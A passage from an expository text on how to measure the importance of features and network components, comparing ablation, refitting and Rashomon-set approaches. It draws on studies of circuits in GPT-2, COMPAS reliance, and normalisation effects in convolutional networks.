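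With 100 held-out cases and a 5 percent significance level, the test rejects the null if 59 or more effects are positive. That rule alone would reject a true null at most 4.4 percent of the time. To bring this maximum to exactly 5 percent, the test also rejects at random, with a probability of about one quarter, when exactly 58 effects are positive. The test assumes the cases are independent and the effects have a continuous distribution.

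AICO differs from LOCO in comparing the original model with itself on altered inputs, instead of with a refitted model.

Giesecke and colleagues tried AICO and LOCO on simulated data with 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome. They trained a neural network on a million cases and repeated the experiment ten times. Both tests found all 12 relevant features every time. At the 5 percent level, AICO never selected an irrelevant feature, and LOCO selected one in two of 70 tests. AICO was also more than a thousand times faster than the next fastest test they tried, whereas LOCO had to retrain the network 19 times.

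The tests differ more when features are redundant. In one variation, an irrelevant feature was an exact copy of a relevant one, and AICO found both significant. LOCO would give both an importance of zero. AICO's result is correct for the trained network, which may use both columns because they are identical.

Correlation affected the rankings too. The feature with the largest coefficient in the simulation had a correlation of 0.85 with another relevant feature. AICO ranked it second of the 12 features, and LOCO ranked it fifth. Giesecke and colleagues regard AICO's relative insensitivity to correlation as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage for someone deciding which data to collect.

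They also applied AICO to a model that predicts credit card defaults from the records of 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. Payment history had the largest effects. Sex, marital status and age had much smaller effects that were still significant at the 1 percent level. All three are protected characteristics under US fair lending law, so an American regulator would want to know whether a model in use depended on them.

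Because the method tests the median, it can miss a feature that greatly improves predictions for 30 percent of cases and slightly worsens the rest. The size of the effect also depends on the value used to replace the feature. In the simulation, a yes-or-no feature ranked first under AICO and sixth under LOCO, and replacing it with its mean instead of the opposite value reduced its score.

### Testing a circuit for unnecessary connections

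A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular task. It consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them, called edges. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed several tests of such claims, including the minimality test, which checks whether a circuit contains edges it does not need.

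To run a circuit on its own, the researchers ablate every edge outside it. They then ablate one edge e inside the circuit as well and measure the average absolute change in the task score, δ(e). The difficulty is deciding how small δ(e) must be for the edge to count as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues answer this by adding edges that are probably useless:

1. Add a random path to the circuit, running from the network's input to its output.
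2. Ablate one randomly chosen new edge on this path and record the change in score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, to get a reference distribution.
4. Count how often δ(e) is larger than the change from a random added edge.

The null hypothesis is that δ(e) exceeds the change from a random added edge more than 90 percent of the time. If a binomial test shows that δ(e) is larger too rarely to be consistent with the null, the edge is unnecessary. The researchers divide the significance level by the number of edges they test, and the whole circuit fails if even one edge is unnecessary.

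The minimality test compares each edge with random edges. If ablating an edge has a larger effect than individually ablating each of 850 out of 1,000 random edges, the test classifies it as unnecessary, because 850 is far below the 900 expected at the boundary. AICO starts from the assumption that a feature is useless and requires evidence that it helps, so with too little data it misses useful features. The minimality test starts from the opposite assumption, that every edge is necessary, so with too few random edges it passes circuits that contain useless edges.

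Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from networks that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit was known in advance, and both passed. A circuit for completing repeated sequences in a small two-layer network also passed. Two circuits in GPT-2 small failed. One completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the researchers could remove about half of its edges without making it a worse match for the full model. The other identifies indirect objects, completing "After Mary and John sat down, John handed the keys to" with "Mary", and they could remove about 20 percent of its edges with little effect. The sixth circuit completes Python documentation, and the paper reports that it passed in the main text but that it failed in the appendix.

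Like LOCO, the test removes one thing at a time, so two edges that carry the same signal can both look unnecessary.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A test with an exact p-value rarely rejects a true null, but we may still learn nothing about the model's normal operation from its response to altered inputs. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the outcome Y is independent of both, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂. On real data its prediction is always zero, and if all the variables have variance 1, its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling X₁ breaks its match with X₂ and raises the error to 3. By this measure X₁ is important, although it contains no information about Y and never affects a prediction on real data.

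Hooker and Mentch show how the same problem arises in models trained in the usual way. They simulated an outcome that depends linearly on several features, five of which had a coefficient of 1. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. For linear regression, it ranked the features correctly. The bias therefore requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to behave differently where it has no data.

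A simpler simulation shows where the bias comes from. The outcome is X₁ plus a little noise, and X₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. On a plot of X₁ against X₂, the training data lie along the diagonal. Shuffling X₂ spreads the points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no data. A random forest predicts by averaging nearby training cases. In those corners, the cases that some of its trees average depend on X₂, so the forest's predictions do too, and X₂ appears important.

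Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on such data and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. A feature's importance can therefore differ between two networks that make the same predictions on every realistic input.

A defender of ablation could correctly answer that the network's response to strange inputs is still a fact about its weights. That response matters if strange inputs are likely, as when a sensor fails, but the argument is a weak defence of ablation when the claim is about how the network makes its ordinary predictions.

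#### Conditional replacement

One solution is to choose replacement values that are plausible given the other features. The researcher replaces a patient's age with one drawn from the distribution for patients with similar records, rather than with the age of a random patient. In the simulation with five equal coefficients, Hooker and Mentch found that this conditional replacement ranked the features in the same order as refitting did, up to random variation, even though the model did not change.

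In the two-predictor regression, for example, with a correlation of 0.9 and both coefficients and variances equal to 1, permuting X₁ raises the mean squared error by 2. Drawing X₁ from its distribution given X₂ raises it by 0.38, twice the increase of 0.19 from refitting without X₁. Hooker and Mentch prove that this factor of two holds for least-squares regression with linearly related predictors.

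Conditional replacement can miss a model's reliance on a feature, which is part of what ablation was meant to detect. If X₂ nearly determines X₁, a conditional draw hardly changes X₁, so ablation raises the loss only slightly even for a model that relies entirely on X₁. A regulator who used this method could miss a lender's dependence on sex if other columns in the data predicted sex well. The method avoids unrealistic inputs by measuring only the information unique to the feature, which is close to what refitting measures.

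It also requires a way to estimate the conditional distribution. The final version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), is subtitled "variable importance requires at least one more model". A researcher must either refit the predictor or model the feature. Borgonovo and colleagues propose several ways to model the feature, including knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve the relationships among them.

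Conditional replacement can also provide a significance test. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) replace a feature in two ways and compare the losses of a fixed model. The first replacement predicts the feature's value from the other features alone. The second also uses the outcome. If the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known, both replacements have the same distribution, and neither should tend to give a lower loss. If it does add information, the second replacement is usually closer to the true value and changes the prediction less. A sign test or similar paired test gives the p-value.

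The p-values are exactly valid if the two prediction rules for the feature are known, and approximately valid if the researcher estimates them well from data. Unlike AICO, the test does not need a separate test set. But its null hypothesis is that the feature and the outcome are independent given the other features, which is a claim about the data. The trained model affects only how likely the test is to detect a violation. So although the test leaves the network's weights unchanged, it does not test whether the network uses the feature.

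#### Optimal ablation

Conditional replacement is hard to apply to internal features because, as Li and Janson note, the values of internal components often determine one another. For example, an attention head's output is an exact function of the activations it reads, so a draw conditional on those activations would always return the original output and change nothing.

Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest loss, measured against the original model's output. There is usually no formula for this constant, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, keeping all the weights fixed.

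No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can do no better. Resample ablation uses a random value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, none of which is lower than the loss from the best one. All these methods delete the same information about the input, so any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing, the insertion of false information.

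For the indirect-object task, Li and Janson compared the results with those of counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value on a similar sentence with different names. Keeping most of the sentence the same reduces conflicts with the rest of the network, but someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for each task. Optimal ablation needs no such pairs, and its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

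Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but cannot always eliminate it, because any constant may give the network false information. In the example with the model X₁ − X₂, the best constant for X₁ is zero. The model then predicts −X₂, and its error rises from 1 to 2, although it never used X₁ on real data.

Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from an altered prompt, and found that for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations did more damage than replacing all of the model's. Inconsistent activations may also explain this result, because a partial replacement mixes two prompts, while a full one gives the network a coherent run on the altered prompt. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

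### Self-repair and the dose law

Spoofing can make an ablation look too harmful, but an ablation can also look too harmless because of self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the ablated one. The first study to map the indirect-object circuit found "backup" heads that seemed to take over when the main heads were ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of the effect to the rescaling of activations and part to a small number of neurons, and concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

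Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is something the network was already doing. They had four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer.

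#### Measuring the dose

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, m, is 4. Let d be the partner's activation minus the statement's own, here −4. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/d.

Leaving the neuron at 6 gives the normal dose of +1, setting it to 4 gives 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1, the signal of the opposite answer. Zero ablation gives −2, twice the opposite signal. If the two activations were 5 and 3 instead of 6 and 2, zero ablation would give −4. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but the dose can also be far from zero when the two activations are similar.

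#### A fixed response

The researchers then measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the answer at each dose. The parts were mostly individual neurons, along with some directions in the outputs of attention heads and other blocks. For each part, they replaced its activation with the value from the partner statement, while holding the core at the corresponding dose in both runs. The contribution E is the resulting fall in the correct answer's score relative to the wrong answer's. E is positive if the part supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it.

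For doses between −1 and +1, they found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction that passes the signal on (positive γ) a relay and one that works against it (negative γ) a counterweight.

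For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact network. It contributes 1 when the core's signal is removed and 4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated networks would see a component that started helping after the damage, even though neither own nor γ had changed.

Of the 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed significance. The researchers chose the directions because their output weights promote or suppress words connected with truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the network as a whole.

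The straight line matters to the argument because a backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. To check, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was 9 percent of a direction's range of response. This supports a gradual response over a sudden switch, but it does not rule out other smooth curves, because the new doses lay between the fitted ones. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and the law fails there.

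The weights provide separate evidence that the response exists before any ablation. Directions whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts the size of the slope but not its sign.

#### The indirect-object circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using the circuit other researchers had already mapped. The core was a pair of heads that copy the correct name into the answer. Ten heads in the circuit lie in later layers, where changes to the core can affect them. Seven of them followed the law, and all were counterweights. Five of these seven were among the supposed backup heads.

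One head had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whichever word the model is about to predict. When the core's signal weakens, the head has less to suppress, so its opposing effect also weakens.

Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers controlled the strong suppressing head together with the core. This suggests that the third head responded to the core mainly through the suppressing head.

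The count of seven heads in GPT-2 depends on the choice of analysis. All ten heads followed the law when the researchers set up the comparison differently. When they left the intact network out of the fit, two of the reachable heads no longer qualified, and one head that the core cannot reach now qualified. Both experiments also cover only tasks with a single-word answer, so it is unknown whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

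### Why compensation is not refitting

Self-repair differs from refitting, although in both cases the rest of the network makes up for a missing feature. During self-repair, later components receive different inputs and produce different outputs, but they use the weights learned when the feature was present. Refitting changes the weights to reduce the loss without the feature. This distinction would hold even if the dose law were wrong and some components switched on only after damage, because the switch would also be part of the existing weights.

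Suppose a core component adds a signal s to the score of the correct answer, and a counterweight subtracts 0.3s, so together they contribute 0.7s. Removing the signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.7s instead of s. The counterweight has stopped subtracting 0.3s without supplying any new information about the answer, although the smaller fall looks like repair.

Suppose another input contains a near-copy of s that the network does not use. As in the two-predictor regression, ablation removes the whole 0.7s because the network still does not use the copy, whereas refitting can recover almost all of it.

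Even with self-repair, ablation therefore still measures what the trained network loses, which is 0.7s in this example. It does not measure the core's direct contribution, which is s, or the loss that would remain after refitting, which is almost nothing.

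## The view that importance belongs to a set of good models

Ablation and refitting both start from one trained model. If many models predict equally well from the same data but use different features, chance partly determines which one a researcher trains, and therefore which features the researcher finds necessary. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that researchers who analyse identical data can then draw different conclusions about which variables matter.

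Refitting does not remove the accident, because another seed could have changed both the base model and the refitted one.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure a variable's importance across all the good models.

### The near-optimal set and its range of reliance

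To define a good model, a researcher chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set, contains every model f in the class for which

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε.

The reference model might be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. It need not be the best model in the class. If it is worse than the best, the limit is looser and the set is larger.

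Fisher and colleagues then measure how much each model in the set relies on a variable:

model reliance = expected loss after permuting the variable / ordinary expected loss.

A value of 1 means that permuting the variable leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest value across the set of good models. If even the largest is close to 1, no good model relies much on the variable, whereas if the smallest is well above 1, every good model relies on it. Unlike LOCO's result, the range does not depend on the fitting algorithm.

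Their main application is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it, so Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible regression models to the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict the COMPAS score itself. They set the tolerance at 10 percent of the cross-validated loss.

| Variables | Reference model's reliance | Range over the near-optimal set | Loss ratio after refitting without them |
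|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.87 |

Permuting race and sex raises the loss of any model in the set by at most 56 percent. Neither the reference model's reliance nor the refit provides such a ceiling. Applying the ceiling to COMPAS requires assuming that some model in the set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, and nobody outside the company can check that assumption.

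### Two identical predictors

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are exact copies with mean zero and variance 1, and Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Every model aX₁ + bX₂ with a + b = 1 makes the same predictions and has a loss of 1. Permuting X₁ changes the prediction by a times the difference between two independent draws of X₁. That adds 2a² to the loss, so the model's reliance on X₁ is 1 + 2a².

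| Coefficients of X₁ and X₂ | Loss | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and −1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The range for each predictor goes down to 1, so a good model can do without either one, but deleting both doubles the loss. The two separate ranges do not show this, and neither does deleting one variable at a time, but a researcher can also permute the pair together. Every model with a loss of 1 has a reliance of 3 on the pair. With a tolerance of 0.1, the range for the pair is 2.24 to 3.39, far above 1.

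A variable importance cloud also shows the trade-off. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) defines it as the collection of all the models' importance scores, with each model's scores kept together. Here, plotting reliance on X₁ against reliance on X₂ for models with no negative coefficients gives a curve from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The curve never passes through (1, 1), where a model would rely on neither feature.

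*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a method for finding pools of near-optimal models that use only a few features. In one comparison, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 with a similar importance score, which suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable.

The top of the range has a weakness. The high score of the model with coefficients 2 and −1, like that of the earlier model X₁ − X₂, comes entirely from inputs that never occur, and larger opposing coefficients would raise the score without limit. With conditional replacement, which Fisher and colleagues also consider, every model's reliance on X₁ would be 1.

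### What a deletion test can prove

Only the bottom of the range matters for deciding whether a feature is dispensable. Let L be the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach without the feature. The feature is dispensable if L is no more than ε above the reference model's loss.

One refitted model within the tolerance is enough to prove this, however the researcher found it, because L cannot be higher than that model's loss. If the refitted model misses the tolerance, L could still fall within it, so the failure proves the feature indispensable only if the refit reached the global optimum. A convex fit does, but training a network may stop at a worse solution, and the researcher cannot tell from the result how much worse it is. Ten failed training runs are stronger evidence than one that the feature is indispensable, but they do not prove it.

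When the base model is the reference and the refit is optimal, the increase in loss from refitting without the feature equals the smallest tolerance at which the feature becomes dispensable. In the earlier regression with a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is 0.19. The refitting view and the set view therefore agree about single features in the convex case, provided both use the same class of models and the same measure of loss. For a network, the measured increase is an upper limit on the threshold.

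These statements concern expected losses. With a finite sample, a researcher also has to allow for error in estimating them.

The need for a global optimum is also visible in how Fisher and colleagues compute the range. For a chosen weight γ, they find the model that minimises

γ × loss + permuted loss.

Call the minimum m. Every model in the class then has a permuted loss of at least m − γ × loss, and dividing by the loss gives

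model reliance ≥ m/loss − γ.

As long as m is not negative, substituting the highest loss that the tolerance allows gives a lower bound on reliance for every good model, including those nobody has fitted. A search over γ finds the highest such bound. If the optimiser stopped at a local minimum, m would be too large and the bound could be wrong. The method is practical for linear models and some kernel-based ones, but Fisher and colleagues described the computation for neural networks as an open problem. They note that finding a good model with a less reliable search is still useful, because the smallest reliance in the set can be no higher than that model's.

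A model can have a reliance of 1 on a variable and still use it. For linear models with squared-error loss, permuting X₁ changes the loss by 2s²β₁β₁*, where s² is the variance of X₁, β₁ is its coefficient, and β₁* is the coefficient that would be best given the rest of the model. If the reliance is 1 or less, this product is zero or negative, so β₁ and β₁* have opposite signs or at least one is zero. Setting β₁ to zero then cannot raise the loss, so a good model stays good without X₁. This guarantee does not extend to networks, because permuting an input might help on some cases and hurt equally on others. Showing that the input is dispensable therefore requires a good network that never receives it.

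de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, also conclude that a researcher has to refit. They consider a model that already predicts as well as possible, and assume that no variable is an exact function of the others. Replacing the values of any variable the model uses then raises its loss, whether or not the best prediction requires that variable. High reliance in one good model, or in a hundred, is therefore no evidence that a feature is indispensable.

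### What the tolerance and the penalty decide

No general principle determines the tolerance. If the tolerance is zero and the reference is a unique best model, the set contains only that model, and every feature it uses is indispensable. This matches the exact sense in which Ryan Tibshirani uses the word for the lasso. With a large enough tolerance, every feature is dispensable. A researcher can avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the threshold, but someone still has to decide whether an increase of 0.19 matters for their purpose. The Next-Door test avoids a fixed tolerance by checking whether the increase is statistically significant, which makes the result depend on the sample size.

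The class of models matters as much as the tolerance, and a penalty can change the class without anyone noticing. Because of its penalty, the lasso's solution is usually not the model with the lowest loss. Take the regression with a correlation of 0.9 again, with both coefficients and all the variances equal to 1, and fit a lasso with λ = 0.5 to unlimited data:

| Model | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Expected squared error |
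|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso with both predictors | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| Lasso refitted without X₁ | 0 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Unpenalised fit without X₁ | 0 | 1.90 | 1.19 |

With the first model as the reference and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 1.36. The lasso refit does not meet this limit, even though it is the exact solution of a convex problem. The unpenalised model without X₁ predicts better than the lasso with both predictors. Convexity guarantees the lowest penalised loss, but the definition of dispensability uses a different quantity.

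One could instead restrict the class to models whose absolute coefficients sum to no more than the base model's 1.47. The best such model without X₁ has an error of 1.37, just over the error limit, so X₁ is indispensable in this class even though it is dispensable among linear models in general. Both answers are correct, and readers can't tell which one applies unless the report states the class.

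The same issue affected the COMPAS analysis. Because the researchers had limited the models' complexity, no model in the class, good or bad, had a reliance on age, prior offences and felony charge above 3.61, the upper end of the range. They caution that COMPAS itself might rely on those variables more.

### Finding the models in the set

Researchers can now list every near-optimal model in some simple classes, such as sparse decision trees, which predict through a short series of yes-or-no questions. An algorithm for these trees can rule out large groups of them without examining each one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists further methods that estimate the near-optimal set for risk scores, additive models and one kind of neural network that classifies images by comparing their parts with learned prototypes.

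Using the whole set of good models instead of just the best one can change which features look important. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) removes each feature in turn, recomputes the best trees, and measures how much worse they become as a group. It compares the feature ranking from 10,000 trees with the ranking from the single best tree, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset. When the best 100 trees replaced the single best tree, tau rose to 0.89 and 0.64.

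Even a complete set of good models depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples with replacement from a dataset of 124 cases. The number of near-optimal trees varied from ten to more than 10,000. On a scale where 0 means no reliance, reliance on one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher would call the variable dispensable given the first resample and essential given the second.

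Their remedy, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, combines the resamples:

1. Resample the data many times.
2. Find the near-optimal set for each resample.
3. For each value k, compute the share of models in each set whose reliance on the variable is at most k.
4. Average these shares over the resamples.

The result is a distribution of importance instead of a range, and it is much less sensitive to chance variation in one sample. Donnelly and colleagues used it to find a gene, LINC00486, that earlier work had not connected with HIV load. But the distribution describes how much good models typically rely on a variable, whereas a variable is dispensable if even one good model can do without it. If only one good tree in 10,000 does without the variable, the variable is dispensable, but that tree barely affects the distribution. For models with continuous weights, the distribution also depends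 on how one measures volume in the space of weights, and different weights can produce the same network function.

#### Sampling networks

For ordinary networks, researchers have to sample the set. The simplest method is to train many networks with different seeds and keep those within the tolerance. A second method adjusts a trained network's weights to move its predictions as far as possible towards other answers without exceeding the tolerance. Both methods require repeated training.

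*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes a method that was between 20 and 5,000 times faster than the alternatives in experiments. It randomly disables some of the units or weights in one trained network, or multiplies the weights by random noise, and keeps the altered networks whose loss stays within the tolerance. It was designed to measure how often good models disagree about individual cases, though according to the paper any sample underestimates the true amount of disagreement.

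A sample has the same limitation for reliance, since it can miss the models with the lowest and highest values. The smallest reliance in a sample can be higher than the smallest in the full set, so sampling can make a feature look more indispensable than it is.

Training without a given input directly searches the part of the set containing networks that do not use it. New seeds and dropout are poor ways to find such a network. Networks trained with the input available will usually make some use of it, whatever their seed. Dropout applied after training leaves the surviving weights unadjusted, and disabling all the weights attached to an input is the same as zero ablation.

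### Whether equally good networks use the same inputs

Samples are more useful for checking the premise of the set view, that good networks differ in what they use. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 8,000 networks in pools of 100. They used three tabular and two image datasets, with four batch sizes for each. Within a pool, the networks differed in their initial weights, the order of the training data, the randomness of dropout, or all three. The tolerance ranged from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy below the best network in the pool.

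On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, accuracy hardly varied. With all three sources of randomness and the smallest batch size, it averaged 86.7 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two near-optimal networks gave different answers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the share was usually below 20 percent. An image counts even if only one network gives a different answer from the rest, so a typical pair of networks may have disagreed less often than these figures suggest.

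The researchers then examined pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same case. They used four attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction, and measured how many of the highest-scoring inputs the two networks shared. The top inputs often differed. On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lower when the initial weights differed than when only the data order or dropout did. On the images, the source of randomness made less difference.

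The number of near-optimal networks is a poor guide to how much their use of inputs varies. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually produced fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more in both their answers and their attributions.

Attribution scores are indirect evidence, however. Different methods can give different scores for the same network, and Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap does not prove that two networks use different mechanisms. A low score also does not show that a network could do without an input.

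Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, found even weaker agreement in a driving task. They trained 116 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them, to predict a car's action from its surroundings. Thirty-two reached at least 95 percent of the best network's performance. For each scene, the researchers ranked 45 features by their importance to each of these 32 networks and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.07, whereas 32 unrelated rankings would give about 0.03.

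The rankings disagree partly because they could describe different objects. Each network first picked out the object it treated as the cause of the action, and its ranking covers only that object's features. Among networks that picked the object human annotators had marked, agreement rose to 0.14. But fewer networks meet this condition in each scene, and W is higher by chance with fewer rankings, so the increase may not reflect better agreement. Rankings from a set of 100 tree-based models agreed more, at 0.32 overall and 0.40 when the models picked the marked object. These rankings also agreed fairly well on which few features mattered most, and much of their disagreement was about the order of the rest.

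## How far ablation and retraining disagree in networks

The choice between the three views can matter in practice because ablation and refitting sometimes give very different answers for neural networks. In one set of experiments, the two methods produced almost equal drops in performance for some networks, but the drops differed more than ninefold for others, even though the networks differed in only one kind of layer.

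### Removing a network's long-range blocks

The experiments come from *Beyond receptive fields*, in which Qing Tian trained networks to label every position in a sequence. In the main task, each sequence is a stretch of a simulated chromosome spliced together from the DNA of two populations. The network must label each of the 4,096 positions with the population it came from. The spliced pieces are so long that most sequences come entirely from one population.

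The networks are convolutional, so each layer computes its output at a position from a small window around that position. They have nine blocks of layers in sequence, and each block's window spreads twice as wide as the previous one's. The convolutions connect each output to 9 input positions with only the first block, and to 2,049 with all nine.

Tian measured the contribution of the last eight blocks by ablation and by retraining. For ablation, Tian removed those blocks from the trained network and evaluated what was left. Each block adds its output to its input, so when a block is removed, its input passes on unchanged. For retraining, Tian trained a network with only the first block, starting from random weights.

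On the simulated chromosomes, averaged over five levels of difficulty, ablation lowered accuracy by 0.351 and retraining lowered it by 0.042, a ratio of 8.3. Tian repeated the comparison on sequences spliced together from real human haplotypes (the DNA of single chromosomes), where ablation lowered accuracy by 0.292 and retraining by 0.018, a ratio of 16.1. A network whose convolutions reach 9 positions does almost as well as one with a longer reach, but someone who saw only the ablation results would conclude that the task requires the longer reach.

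#### How information bypasses the convolutions

The explanation lies in the normalisation layers, which keep activations in a standard range by computing

z = (x − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of some set of activations. If that set covers the whole sequence, every output depends on every input position, however narrow the windows are. The mean also reveals roughly what share of the sequence comes from each population. When most sequences come from only one population, that share is nearly the whole answer.

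Tian tested how much this information helps on an artificial task whose best possible accuracy can be calculated. The maximum is 0.976 for a method that uses the whole sequence and about 0.55 for one that uses only 9 positions. A trained network whose convolutions covered 9 positions scored 0.967.

A researcher who altered one activation at a time would easily overlook this route. In one of Tian's networks, each mean covers more than 32,000 activations, so changing a single activation has a negligible effect on the output elsewhere. But adding the same amount to all of them leaves z unchanged, so the combined effect of the other activations on each output must exactly cancel the effect of that output's own activation.

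The blocks Tian removed contain their own normalisation layers, so ablation removes part of this route along with the convolutions. To test whether the route explains the disagreement, Tian changed only which activations the normalisation statistics are computed over. The table gives the loss of accuracy at one difficulty level, averaged over three seeds.

| Normalisation | What the statistics cover | Ablation cost | Retraining cost | Ratio |
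|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Per position | Channels at one position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Batch | Whole sequences in training, fixed constants afterwards | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Whole sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Group | Groups of channels over the whole sequence | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

The two measures differ by a factor of nine or more when the statistics span the current sequence, and nearly agree otherwise. Batch normalisation is a useful check because it computes statistics over whole sequences during training but uses constants at evaluation. The statistics therefore cannot carry information at evaluation, and its ratio is low.

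The drop in accuracy from ablation is about the same in every row, and nearly all the variation is in the drop after retraining. With group normalisation, the ablated network's accuracy is about 0.55 and the retrained network's is 0.92. With per-position normalisation, the figures are 0.51 and 0.58. Random guessing would give 0.5, so ablation leaves both networks close to chance and doesn't show which network's task needs the blocks.

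#### Severed route or unadjusted weights

Tian attributes the disagreement to ablation cutting a shared path, so that the path's value is counted as the value of the removed blocks. The control is strong evidence that the sequence-wide statistics are responsible, because nothing else differs between the networks. It is less clear that the missing normalisation layers do the damage. The ablated network keeps three of its 19 normalisation layers, and the retrained network works with only those three. Part of the shared path therefore survives ablation, but the ablated network cannot use it with weights that were trained with all 19 layers. Tian's account also includes this failure, which is the same as in the regression with two correlated predictors, where X₂ remains available but its coefficient stays too small.

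Tian treats the ratios of 1.1 to 1.3 as the disagreement normally expected when there is no path to sever. But those networks had almost nothing to replace the lost blocks, so their low ratios do not show that adaptation would make little difference in a network with a good substitute. Retraining only the last layer of the ablated network would help separate the two explanations by showing how much accuracy a small adjustment recovers.

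#### A false trend

Ablation can also overstate how much a component's importance differs between tasks. In a milder version of the experiment, Tian removed only the six blocks with the widest windows and calculated how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. After ablation alone, 79 percent remained on the easiest task and 28 percent on the hardest, which suggests that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks. After retraining, 97 percent remained on the easiest task and 90 percent on the hardest.

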